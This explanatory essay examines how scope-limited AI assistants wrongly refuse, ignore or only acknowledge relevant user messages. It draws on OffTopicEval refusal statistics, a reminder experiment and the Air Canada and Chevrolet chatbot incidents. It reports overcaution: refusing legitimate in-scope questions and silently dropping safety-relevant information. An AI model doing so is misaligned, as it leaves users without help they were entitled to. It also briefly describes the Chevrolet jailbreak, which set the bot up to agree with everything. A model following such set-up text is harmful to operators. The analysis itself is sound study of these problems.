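# How Narrow Task Instructions Lead AI Assistants to Dismiss Relevant User Contributions

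## How an assistant is confined to one task and what it can wrongly dismiss

Many companies, schools and public bodies run a chat assistant that has one job, such as booking appointments, teaching a lesson or fixing a bug in a program. The assistant usually runs on a large language model, software that learned from a vast amount of text to converse about almost anything. That breadth is awkward for a business with one purpose. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of shopping bots that offer coding advice. Developers therefore narrow the model, which can fail in two ways. The assistant may still answer questions unrelated to its job, or it may mistake a relevant question, correction or idea for an off-topic one and refuse it, steer away from it or ignore it.

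An operator is the business or developer that deploys the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses this term and allows operators to restrict Claude to a core use case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the same party the "developer." An assistant's scope is the set of requests and topics that the operator wants it to handle.

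### Three ways to narrow a model

The simplest way to confine an assistant to one task is with the system prompt, the text an operator puts before the conversation to tell the model its role, task and limits. In the experiments of Yunis and colleagues, this prompt had two sentences. One restricted the model to a named task, such as sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), and the other told it to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that."

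Prompts for products tend to be longer. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 of them for *OffTopicEval*, a benchmark of how well models keep to an assigned role. One defines MediScheduler, an assistant for medical appointments. It may suggest slots, confirm and cancel bookings, send reminders and explain which documents a patient should have ready. It may not give medical advice, interpret test results or discuss politics, finance or entertainment. The prompt supplies one apology that the model must repeat word for word when a request is outside its scope.

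A model reads the system prompt together with the user's message, so it judges relevance while it composes the reply. This allows it to use good sense, but it can also make its replies inconsistent, and the prompt itself can cause some of that inconsistency. MediScheduler's prompt requires the fixed apology for restricted questions. Yet in the prompt's example, a patient asks whether to take antibiotics, and the approved reply declines to advise, refers the patient to a doctor and offers to book a visit to discuss it. The prompt therefore gives the model two precedents for the same kind of question, and the reply in the example is much more useful to the patient than the fixed apology.

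An off-topic filter is a separate classifier, often a second language model, that compares the user's message with the stated scope and can block it before the assistant answers. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) reduces the task to deciding whether the message is relevant to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the documentation for a ready-made filter, gives a sample set-up for an online shop. The operator describes the business in two sentences (order status, returns, shipping, product questions) and sets a confidence threshold of 0.7, at which the filter flags a message. NVIDIA's *Topic control* has a second model read a list of topic rules and output "off-topic" when a message breaks one. If the operator lets the filter block the messages it flags, the assistant never judges them itself, however much latitude its system prompt allows.

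Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples, happens even earlier, before any user has written. Yunis and colleagues typically used 2,048 requests that the model should accept, with proper answers, and 2,048 that it should reject, each with the same stock refusal. The tendency to decline is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, where an operator cannot read or edit it like a prompt.

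Operators also combine these layers. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A quick call to a language model first filters out sales pitches, job applications and spam. If a message passes but the archive's documentation does not cover it, the system prompt tells the assistant to say so and direct the user elsewhere. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a university policy assistant with checks before it searches its documents, while the model writes, and after the draft is finished, when the system can correct or reject it. A student who gets a refusal from such a system may have no way of knowing which layer produced it.

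### A dental clinic's assistant

Suppose a dental clinic deploys an assistant and instructs it to discuss only appointments. Most patients write to book, move or cancel appointments, which is plainly in scope. But one patient takes a blood thinner, a medicine that slows clotting, and asks whether it matters for Tuesday's extraction. Another says the address the assistant gave is out of date. A third asks for a Python script.

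The script is out of scope, and hardly anyone would want the clinic's assistant to write it. The other two messages are adjacent contributions, which means the stated scope does not name them but they are relevant to the task or its purpose. An appointment is useful only if the patient goes to the right building and the dentist can safely pull the tooth.

This middle group is hard partly because operators usually don't give their reason for the restriction in the prompt. The clinic may have written "only appointments" to keep a chatbot from giving medical advice. In that case, it would not want the chatbot to assess the blood thinner, but it would presumably still want the dentist to hear about it before Tuesday. The address poses a different problem because the wrong one may be in the system prompt itself. The patient would then be contradicting the operator, and the assistant often cannot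 check who is right.

In both cases, a sensible response lies between answering and declining. The assistant can leave the medical question to the dentist and offer to pass it on, if it has the means, or tell the patient to call before the visit. It can say that the address may be wrong and ask the patient to confirm it with the clinic. Neither reply requires the assistant to give medical advice or trust a stranger's word over the operator's.

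Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a message is relevant to an assistant's task. If the task is scheduling dental patients, a request for a Python script that sorts a year of appointments by date is irrelevant, even though it is full of scheduling words. "I started warfarin last week" doesn't mention an appointment, but warfarin is a common blood thinner, and taking it may affect whether Tuesday's appointment can go ahead. Torkian and Zhou describe a similar problem in university advising, where strict checks give dead-end refusals to legitimate policy questions that happen to contain an out-of-scope trigger term. Their remedy is to search the permitted documents for the topic of the rejected question and offer the student a rephrased version to click on. They left the question of whether this helps students to later studies.

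### What users contribute and how an assistant dismisses it

Adjacent contributions come in at least four kinds, each needing a different response from the assistant. A question, like the one about the blood thinner, needs an answer or a referral to someone who has one. A correction, like the new address, requires the assistant to doubt something that it or the operator has already stated. New information may need hardly any reply but should change what happens next. For example, a patient who mentions using a wheelchair needs a ground-floor room. A user may also propose an alternative method, as when a patient told to cancel Tuesday and rebook suggests keeping Tuesday as a consultation and moving only the extraction.

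*PIORS* (2024) sorts messages this way in a simulated hospital reception, where a model playing the patient chooses among four actions: supply information, ask for an explanation or disagree with the nurse, accept the referral and leave, or bring up something unrelated, such as a hobby. Unrelated messages like that are easy to recognize, but the blood thinner would be harder to place because it is medical information that nobody at the desk has asked for.

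An assistant can also dismiss a message in different ways. It can refuse, saying that it cannot or will not help, or redirect, pointing to something else without dealing with the message. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) calls these direct and indirect refusal. Counting every redirection as a refusal is too harsh for a narrow assistant, because some redirections are the right response. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies how 16 models responded to 200 harmful requests, and separates responses that only propose another topic from those that immediately provide a substantive alternative. The study didn't cover appointment desks, but the same distinction applies to them. For the patient with the blood thinner, "I can only help with appointments" is a dismissal, while "Please ask the dentist before Tuesday; here is the number" is an appropriate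 redirection.

The third form is acknowledgment without uptake. For example, the assistant thanks the patient for the new address but puts the old one in the next confirmation. Uptake means using what the user contributed in the next step. The term is familiar from research on teaching, where *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), a software library for analyzing classroom talk, measures how teachers build on what students contribute. Acknowledging a contribution is different and often takes less effort. *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems* draws on a 1989 account by Clark and Schaefer, in which acknowledgment is one of five ways, differing in strength, to show understanding. People also acknowledge AI assistants without uptake. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) records students who answered an assistant with "I understand" and then moved straight on to something unrelated.

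The fourth is silent omission, which is probably the hardest for a user to notice. A patient writes, "Please move my extraction to Wednesday, and does it matter that I take a blood thinner?" The assistant moves the extraction and ignores the question. The MediScheduler prompt that Lei and colleagues wrote comes close to requiring this, because it tells the assistant to ignore any unrelated request within a scheduling message and reply only about scheduling. The prompt's example is a request for help with hacking a Wi-Fi router, where silence does an honest patient no harm. If a model applied the rule to the medication question, the patient could reasonably conclude that the medicine did not matter. An open refusal would at least prompt the patient to ask elsewhere, which is why Askell and Carlsmith want Claude always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with.

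To catch the last two forms, an evaluator has to look at what the assistant did, not just what it said. Li and colleagues followed this rule in their coding because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. Similarly, an assistant may reply "noted!" and then ignore what the user contributed.

Models also refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones on the surface, a problem unrelated to scope that *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) calls over-refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a player asking how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The clinic's assistant would make the same mistake if it balked at a patient's question about whether the dentist will "kill the nerve". If it dismissed a patient's mention of a blood thinner because that is not an appointment, it would instead be misjudging relevance.

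### Two errors and two rates

Once somebody has decided which messages the assistant should take up, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Assistant takes it up | Assistant dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| It should take the message up | Correct: it moves a cleaning to Thursday | Mistaken dismissal: it ignores the new address |
| It should decline the message | Off-task answer: it writes the Python script | Correct: it declines the script |

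*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes detecting out-of-scope requests from a model's internal activity. It warns that both false rejects and false accepts can do harm, and that false rejects may be more common for some topics and groups of users than others, which an overall average would hide.

Researchers usually report the correct outcomes as two rates. The in-scope acceptance rate is the share of in-scope messages that the assistant answers, and the out-of-scope refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope messages that it declines. If the clinic's assistant answers 57 of 60 in-scope messages and declines 18 of 20 out-of-scope messages, its acceptance rate is 95% and its refusal rate is 90%.

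Neither rate is very informative alone, since an assistant that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. Lei and colleagues therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The clinic's assistant scores about 92%. An assistant that refuses everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

Some models wrongly refuse questions within their assigned task, and others answer questions outside it. In 2025 tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, accepted only 65% of in-scope questions while refusing 98% of plainly off-topic ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, accepted 99.9% of in-scope questions but refused only 8% of the off-topic ones. Larger models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1, scored 95% or more on both measures, so a model can do well on both when the cases are clear.

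Adjacent messages complicate the arithmetic. Suppose the clinic receives 20 of them in addition to the 80 above, and two assistants behave identically except that A takes up 5 of the 20 and B takes up 15.

| How the evaluator labels the 20 adjacent messages | A: accepts / refuses | B: accepts / refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 95% / 90% | 95% / 90% |
| Counts them as in-scope | 77.5% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
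| Counts them as out-of-scope | 95% / 82.5% | 95% / 57.5% |

B is the better assistant under one labeling and much worse under another, and if the evaluator leaves out the adjacent messages, the two assistants look the same. *OffTopicEval* tends to leave adjacent messages out of its in-scope set and to count them as out-of-scope. Lei and colleagues kept only in-scope questions that all three of their annotators judged to be in scope, which favors the obvious ones. To pick out-of-scope questions, they had a model sort exam questions by topic. The sorting instructions include a class for questions with a "meaningful bridge" to the assistant's domain, such as an adult diabetes question put to a children's nutrition assistant. They label this class out-of-domain, along with ambiguous cases. A model can therefore score well on this benchmark and still turn away the patient with the blood thinner.

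## Two views of how strictly an assistant should keep to its task

Whether the clinic's assistant is wrong to turn away the patient with the blood thinner depends on how it should read the words "only appointments." On the strict view, they set a limit, and the assistant should decline whatever the operator did not list. On the purposive view, they are shorthand for what the clinic wants, so the assistant should consider whether taking up an unlisted message would serve that. People on both sides accept that an operator may narrow a product for its own reasons, and both would have the assistant refuse the Python script, but they disagree about unlisted messages that are more closely related to the clinic's work.

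### The case for a strict limit

Operators could defend even the blunt two-sentence prompt that Yunis and colleagues tested, because they are responsible for what their assistants say. A clinic can train a receptionist and ask afterwards what the receptionist said, but its assistant may hold hundreds of conversations a day that nobody at the clinic reads. Each additional topic the assistant covers is another it can get wrong, and the clinic is responsible for those errors. Model developers have the same worry. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

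This argument assumes that a refusal does the operator little harm, which is often but not always true. If the assistant books Tuesday's extraction and ignores the fact that the patient takes a blood thinner, the dentist may have to send the patient home. The clinic then loses the appointment slot and may lose the patient's business.

A strict limit is also easier to test. The clinic can write 200 messages, half about appointments and half about other things, and count the errors before any patient uses the assistant. Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgment to rules for Claude, but they acknowledge that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense where errors have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility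 would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A clinic worried about chatbots giving medical advice could plausibly argue that all three conditions apply.

No operator can list every relevant message. Suppose the clinic adds medicines to its list, then allergies, then wheelchair access. A patient could still write that the friend who was going to drive her home after sedation has fallen ill. Testing may not expose the gap, because someone who didn't think of such a message when writing the rule probably won't think of it when writing the test.

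A good reply to this is to give the assistant a catch-all rule. For anything unlisted, it says that it cannot help and gives the clinic's phone number. Whoever writes the rule doesn't have to foresee what patients will ask, and the rule is easy to check. But the assistant then treats every unlisted message alike. The patient on warfarin gets the same sentence as the person who wanted a script, with no hint that it is worth calling the clinic before Tuesday.

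A third argument is that if a scheduling assistant answers a trivia question that its prompt plainly excludes, the operator has reason to doubt that it will follow a subtler rule, such as never revealing who else has an appointment that day. The answer seems to be a sound warning sign, at least when the prompt really excludes the question.

A narrow task instruction is a weak guarantee that a model will keep to its task correctly. GPT-4o mini's results on *OffTopicEval* showed that a model can reliably refuse off-topic questions and still misjudge its own job. When a model answers a question outside the topics its prompt lists, it may have failed to follow the prompt, or its developer may have trained it to interpret scopes broadly. To tell these apart, a tester needs a prompt that explicitly excludes the topic.

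### Air Canada's refund and Chevrolet's one-dollar car

People who argue for tighter control of customer chatbots regularly cite two incidents. The first began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow bereavement claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

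British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a static page or comes from a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

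A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but this one directly supports the premise about responsibility. It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that operators should narrow the topics. Answering passengers' questions about fares is central to an airline assistant's job. To prevent the error by narrowing topics alone, Air Canada would have had to exclude fare rules altogether, leaving Moffatt without an answer to an ordinary question. The airline could instead have restricted how the chatbot answered, allowing it only to quote the policy page, without narrowing its topics.

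The ruling in *Moffatt* may also help explain why operators lean toward refusal. Negligent misrepresentation requires a misleading statement, and "I can't help with that" is rarely misleading. An operator guided by the ruling will fear wrong answers more than dismissals, regardless of which harms customers more.

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and would do things unrelated to cars. Business Insider reported at the time that one visitor had it write Python code. Another, Chris Bakke, instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by declaring a legally binding offer. When he then said that he wanted a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and had a budget of one dollar, the chatbot agreed. Screenshots spread widely, the dealership took the chatbot down, and Bakke did not get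 the car.

A tighter scope would have stopped the chatbot from writing Python code, provided the model obeyed it. But the request for a one-dollar Tahoe was in scope, since it came from a customer asking to buy a Chevrolet from a Chevrolet dealer. An off-topic filter might have caught Bakke's set-up message, because an order to agree with everything isn't about cars, but he could have put the order and the request into one message about a Tahoe. The chatbot had no limit on its authority. The dealership could have set one outside the model by requiring a salesperson to confirm every price.

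Moffatt asked something the chatbot was there to answer, and Bakke was playing a trick, so neither incident involved an adjacent contribution. The two cases are good reasons to control what an assistant asserts and what it can commit its operator to, but they don't settle what it should do when a patient mentions taking a blood thinner.

### Reading a scope by its purpose

An operator writes a short scope to get certain results, before any user has said anything. If a user then sends a message the operator didn't foresee, the operator hasn't decided against responding to it. The argument is that the model should therefore do what the operator would have wanted, if it can work that out. A new receptionist told to "stick to appointments" would still write down a patient's report that the clinic's address is out of date. Teachers do something similar when they build on a student's valid method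 that wasn't in the lesson plan.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to lean toward helping when a user raises a task that the system prompt neither covers nor excludes, and to judge what falls "within the spirit of the operator's instructions." In their example, a user asks a general coding question, but the prompt is about customer service for one software product. Claude can typically help, because the operator would probably want it to.

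They treat ambiguous instructions the same way. For example, an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not anticipated users who write in French, or may have wanted English whatever language the user writes in. If nothing else in the prompt settles it, Claude might answer formally in both languages.

Considering an instruction's purpose can make an assistant more generous, but it can also make it stricter when the instruction is an explicit restriction. Askell and Carlsmith imagine an airline whose prompt forbids any discussion of current weather, even if a customer asks. Although this looks like withholding useful information when taken out of context, a new employee would guess that the airline did not want to seem to give authoritative word on delays, and would tell customers that they couldn't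 discuss the weather. Claude should do the same, and should give operators the benefit of the doubt even when it cannot think of the reason for an instruction. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give.

The instruction "only appointments" falls between these examples. Taken literally, "only" excludes everything unlisted, but the clinic probably never thought about medicines when it wrote the prompt. The coding prompt just sets a focus, and the airline's prompt names weather as a forbidden subject, so neither example settles how to read the clinic's instruction.

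The nearest guidance is in the limits that Askell and Carlsmith put on operators. When an operator and a user want different things, Claude should side with the operator unless that would mean, for example, withholding information in ways that damage users' interests or keeping users from help they urgently need. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, even when it can't say why, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. In the clinic case, the operator could stop Claude from assessing the warfarin, but Claude would still have to tell the user that it can't help with that question, rather than move the appointment and ignore it.

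OpenAI now takes a similar view, though it started from a more rule-bound one. Its first Model Spec, from 2024, gave the developer's instructions precedence over the user's when they conflicted. In one example, a developer has told a mathematics tutor to give hints and not solutions. When a student orders the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve a quadratic equation, the ideal reply keeps to the restriction while starting on the problem with the student. By March 2026, OpenAI was asking its models to follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict.

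OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new text discusses following both letter and spirit at greater length and asks the model to consider other evidence about what the source of an instruction wants. If the instruction is still ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can and seek clarification as needed.

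According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's new Spec, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that people "did not fully anticipate," while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI instead wants the model to raise considerations that the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. It applies the same approach to developers' instructions.

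That last step is harder when the instruction sets the assistant's scope. OpenAI's remedy works well for a user who is about to send an angry email, because the model can ask that user. But the clinic wrote its prompt weeks ago, and Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to assume that the operator isn't in the conversation unless context suggests otherwise. So the assistant has to either decide for itself what the clinic would say, which OpenAI warns against, or do something the clinic would be unlikely to object to, such as referring the patient to the front desk.

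It is uncertain how much either document changes what assistants do in practice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which include most adjacent contributions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." OpenAI can check how well models follow the document with a set of tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Anthropic also warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

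### Invented links and unstated reasons

If an assistant accepts any request that serves the operator's purpose, users can make up a reason why theirs does. Someone who wants a free Python script need only say that it is for sorting dental appointments. A strict assistant refuses whatever the excuse, but a purposive one has to evaluate such excuses thousands of times a day, some of them from people who enjoy trying to fool it. This is probably the best objection to the purposive view, and it gains some force from the case of Chris Bakke, who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar.

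The risk that a user will invent a link to the task is more serious for some messages than for others. A patient has little to gain by falsely claiming to take warfarin, and if the assistant responds by telling the patient to check with the dentist, the lie leads only to an unnecessary phone call. Askell and Carlsmith draw a similar line when they ask for more caution toward instructions that would unlock behavior than toward those that make Claude more conservative. The false address is a middle case. The assistant risks little by reporting the possible error to the clinic, but if it changes the address for every later patient, it lets a stranger control its records. Users can gain from inventing a link when they want discounts, refunds or free labor, so an operator has good reason to be strict about those requests.

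So the purposive view needs a better test than whether a user can connect a message to the task. The assistant could consider what the operator would lose if the user's story were false, and respond accordingly. A clinic would lose very little if most messages adjacent to the task were false, as long as the assistant passes the information on and doesn't act on it alone.

Unstated reasons are harder to deal with, because the model has no way to discover them. A clinic's insurer may have insisted that no chatbot discuss medicines. A bank may forbid its assistant to explain why a transfer is on hold because, in many countries, it is a crime to tip off a customer about a money-laundering report. If the assistant reasons that the bank's general purpose is to serve customers, and that a customer who asks deserves a frank answer, it could break the law on the bank's behalf by explaining the hold.

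Defenders of the purposive view can answer that such reasons nearly always rule out a particular kind of content and hardly ever a referral. The bank's assistant can say that it can't discuss the hold and give a number to call. But this means giving up substantive help whenever a hidden reason is plausible. What remains is close to the strict operator's catch-all, except that the assistant notices which messages matter and makes sure the patient knows.

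Operators could remove much of the difficulty by explaining the restriction in the prompt. A clinic could write, "Discuss only appointments. We do not want a chatbot giving medical advice. If a patient mentions anything that could affect a visit, tell them to call the front desk." This is still short, and a tester can check it. It would not cover every case, but the model would no longer have to guess whether the clinic meant to exclude a patient's medicines or forgot about them.

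### Asking before refusing

When it's unclear what a user means, an assistant can also ask, and some users say they want this. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience refusals when they turn to language models for mental health support in *Beyond the Single Turn*. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 surveyed users had run into refusals.

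In some of their stories, the model misjudges what is relevant. One man was chatting about getting older and remarked that a single drink now makes him tired, when a couple never used to. The model replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. A woman was thinking through the ritual uses of a prayer when the model told her that it could not break curses. In both conversations the model seems to have reacted to the mention of alcohol or ritual and missed what the person was doing.

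Both of these users wanted the model to ask what they meant before it refused. The man suggested that it say what it thought he meant and check whether that was right. He understood why safeguards exist, but pointed out that most people who use a model want help and are not trying to trick it. The professionals made a related point from clinical practice. Discussing a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine, one of them said that a clinician would want to know what the person was seeking from the drug.

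These findings may not fully carry over to a dental clinic, because the study looked at safety refusals, in which the model avoided a sensitive subject, and no operator had confined it to a narrow job. The participants were volunteers who all lived in one country. Tang and colleagues took their survey scenarios mainly from news stories and Reddit posts, which they acknowledge lean toward bad experiences. They also showed the interviewees six design recommendations drawn from the survey, so some participants may have been agreeing with a suggestion instead of making one. Nobody tested whether a clarifying question leads to better outcomes. The study is good evidence that some people want a clarifying question, and of what a misplaced refusal feels like, but it can't show how common either is.

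Participants rated the refusals in the scenarios close to the middle of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with averages of 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals. The professionals generally supported sending people to human care, since a model's improvised answer could do more damage in a crisis. One user had come to prefer blunt refusals over gentle changes of subject because she at least knew what had happened. This is a reason to prefer a fixed apology to an assistant that smoothly avoids the question.

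The clinic's assistant could ask a question like "Is this about Tuesday's extraction?", which takes one turn and would often settle whether a message is relevant. But the script-seeker could tell from the question what to answer, and the reply can't show what the clinic wants. Asking too often is also a problem. Askell and Carlsmith list needless clarifying questions on simple agentic tasks, where the model carries out steps on its own, among the habits that make Claude annoying.

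### Which facts would settle it

Part of this dispute is about values, because off-task answers mostly harm the operator and mistaken dismissals mostly harm the user. But much of it depends on facts that someone could find out.

The relative cost of the two errors matters most, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose an assistant must either take up an unlisted message or dismiss it. Let *p* be the probability that the operator, with full knowledge, would want it taken up. Let *D* be the cost of dismissing such a message and *F* the cost of answering one that the operator wanted declined. Taking it up is better on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

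*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If wrongly dismissing a relevant message does nine times as much harm as answering an off-task one, the assistant should take up any message with more than a 10% chance of being relevant. If answering an off-task message does nine times as much harm, the assistant should wait until it is 90% sure the message is relevant. A strict operator and a purposive one may therefore agree about how relevant the blood thinner probably is and still want opposite behavior. Many of the hard cases end in a referral because it reduces the harm from both errors.

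The frequency of mistaken dismissals matters too. If nearly every unlisted message were a prank or a request for free code, *p* would be low and a strict scope would do little damage. But if a tenth of a clinic's messages were like the one about the blood thinner, mishandling even a minority of them could do considerable damage. Finding the actual share requires someone to read real conversations with the operator's purpose in mind.

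It is also unclear whether tightening the scope causes the dismissals. The man who mentioned his drinking was refused even though no operator had restricted the assistant. A clinic's assistant might refuse to discuss warfarin for the same reason, that its developer trained it to be careful with medical subjects, and then a looser prompt would not help the patient. A fair comparison would give the same model the same messages under a loose prompt and a tight one, and count how many more it dismisses under the tight one.

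Finally, the strict view relies heavily on testing, but ordinary tests may not reveal a mistaken dismissal. An off-task answer can be captured in a screenshot that thousands of people may share, as happened with the Watsonville dealership. But a patient who is told "I can only help with appointments" will most likely close the window, and the exchange will appear in the clinic's records as a correctly declined medical question.

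## Do restrictive system prompts make models refuse questions that belong to the task?

Under the same restrictive prompts, some models refuse over a third of the questions that plainly belong to their task, while others refuse almost none. The main evidence is *OffTopicEval*, which Lei and colleagues released in September 2025. It clearly shows that these refusals happen, but it is weaker evidence that the restriction causes them, because every assistant in the main test had a restrictive prompt.

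### What *OffTopicEval* measured

Besides MediScheduler, the benchmark's 21 assistants include a banking helper and a package tracker. Each gets 50 in-scope questions per language, in English, Chinese and Hindi, for a total of 1,050 in each language. The out-of-scope questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as astronomy, law and accounting. Every assistant gets the same 3,351 of these per language, plus its own disguised versions, which are harder to recognize as off-topic. In total, each model gets more than 220,000 questions.

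The in-scope questions are multiple-choice too. ChatGPT read each assistant's prompt, chose five topics and wrote ten questions on each. Real patients don't send multiple-choice questions to a booking assistant, and a model might refuse one because it looks like homework, even if the topic is in scope. Some acceptance rates may therefore be lower than they would be in ordinary use.

The team tested 20 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, and six commercial ones, which it tested only in English. These are some of the English results, in percent:

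| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised out-of-scope refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
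| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused 2 of the 1,050 in-scope questions, and GPT-4o mini refused 370. Both had the same prompts, so a restrictive prompt doesn't necessarily make a model refuse in-scope questions.

Size explains only part of the difference, and how each developer trained its model probably matters more. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B are both small, but Llama-3.1 8B accepted 99.52% of in-scope questions and refused only 25% of the plain exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, refused 55 in-scope questions.

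Some models also refuse more in-scope questions in some languages than in others. In the main results, Mistral 24B accepted 73% of in-scope questions in English, 71% in Chinese and 49% in Hindi, while Llama-3.3 70B stayed above 98% in all three. Perhaps models are more likely to refuse a question when they can only partly interpret it. A clinic that tests its assistant only in English could miss a serious problem for patients who write in Hindi.

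### A reminder after the user's message

Lei and colleagues suspected that the user's message, which comes just before the reply, makes the model follow the system prompt less closely. They therefore added a reminder after the message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table gives the percentages before and after they added the reminder.

| Model and language | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised out-of-scope refused |
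|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, English | 99.62 → 98.29 | 69.73 → 98.40 | 4.21 → 85.43 |
| GPT-5, English | 99.05 → 98.19 | 98.38 → 99.33 | 63.35 → 73.36 |
| Mistral 24B, English | 73.14 → 79.65 | 99.91 → 99.99 | 76.44 → 99.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, English | 96.67 → 56.57 | 98.86 → 100 | 37.32 → 93.81 |
| Gemma-3 27B, English | 73.71 → 37.14 | 94.22 → 97.42 | 18.21 → 69.30 |
| Mistral 24B, Hindi | 66.57 → 18.57 | 99.83 → 100 | 94.74 → 99.74 |

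In English, the reminder made Llama-3.3 70B refuse far more out-of-scope questions and barely changed how many in-scope questions it accepted. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 456 in-scope questions, up from 35. It also refused many more disguised out-of-scope questions, but it had already refused nearly all the plain ones. An operator whose users rarely try to trick the assistant would therefore turn away many legitimate questions for little added protection.

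Mistral 24B accepted more in-scope questions in English but far fewer in Hindi. Its starting acceptance rate in Hindi is uncertain, because it is 48.95% in the main results and 66.57% in the reminder experiment. The rate fell to 18.57%, which is a large drop even from the lower figure.

Lei and colleagues conclude that reminders like this strengthen refusal "without materially compromising helpfulness." That conclusion fits the results for Llama-3.3 and GPT-5 in English, but not those for Flash-Lite, Gemma-3 27B or Mistral in Hindi.

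This experiment is better evidence of cause than the main results, since only the added text changes while the model and the questions stay the same. However, besides emphasizing the scope, the added text, given in full in the paper's appendix, tells the model to say whether it will respond or refuse, and to begin with "Yes" or "No." A model may refuse more often because the reminder presents refusal as one of two choices. It may also follow the instruction to forget the text above too literally and disregard the question, which is part of that text.

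A second version of the experiment suggests that asking a model to choose between responding and refusing can itself lower acceptance. The model was told to restate the question in its shortest form and then decide whether to respond or refuse. Although this instruction didn't mention the system prompt, Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions still fell to 81.93%. The restating may have contributed, but a renewed focus on the system prompt can't fully explain the losses.

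### What a single score hides

Lei and colleagues rank the models by the harmonic mean of in-scope acceptance and out-of-scope refusal, after averaging the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 100% of plain out-of-scope questions and 93.81% of disguised ones, an average of 96.905%. It accepted 56.57% of in-scope questions, so its score is

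2 × 56.57 × 96.905 / (56.57 + 96.905) ≈ 71.44.

An ordinary average would be about 76.7, so the harmonic mean penalizes the extra refusals, but only mildly. Without the reminder, the score was 79.90 and the model refused 3% of legitimate questions. With it, the model refused 43%, but the score fell by less than 9 points.

The score also doesn't show which error a model makes. GPT-4o mini scored 77.07 and Qwen-3 235B, a large model from Alibaba, scored 77.77, but GPT-4o mini refused 370 in-scope questions and Qwen-3 refused 10. Qwen-3 lost its points by refusing only 29% of the disguised questions.

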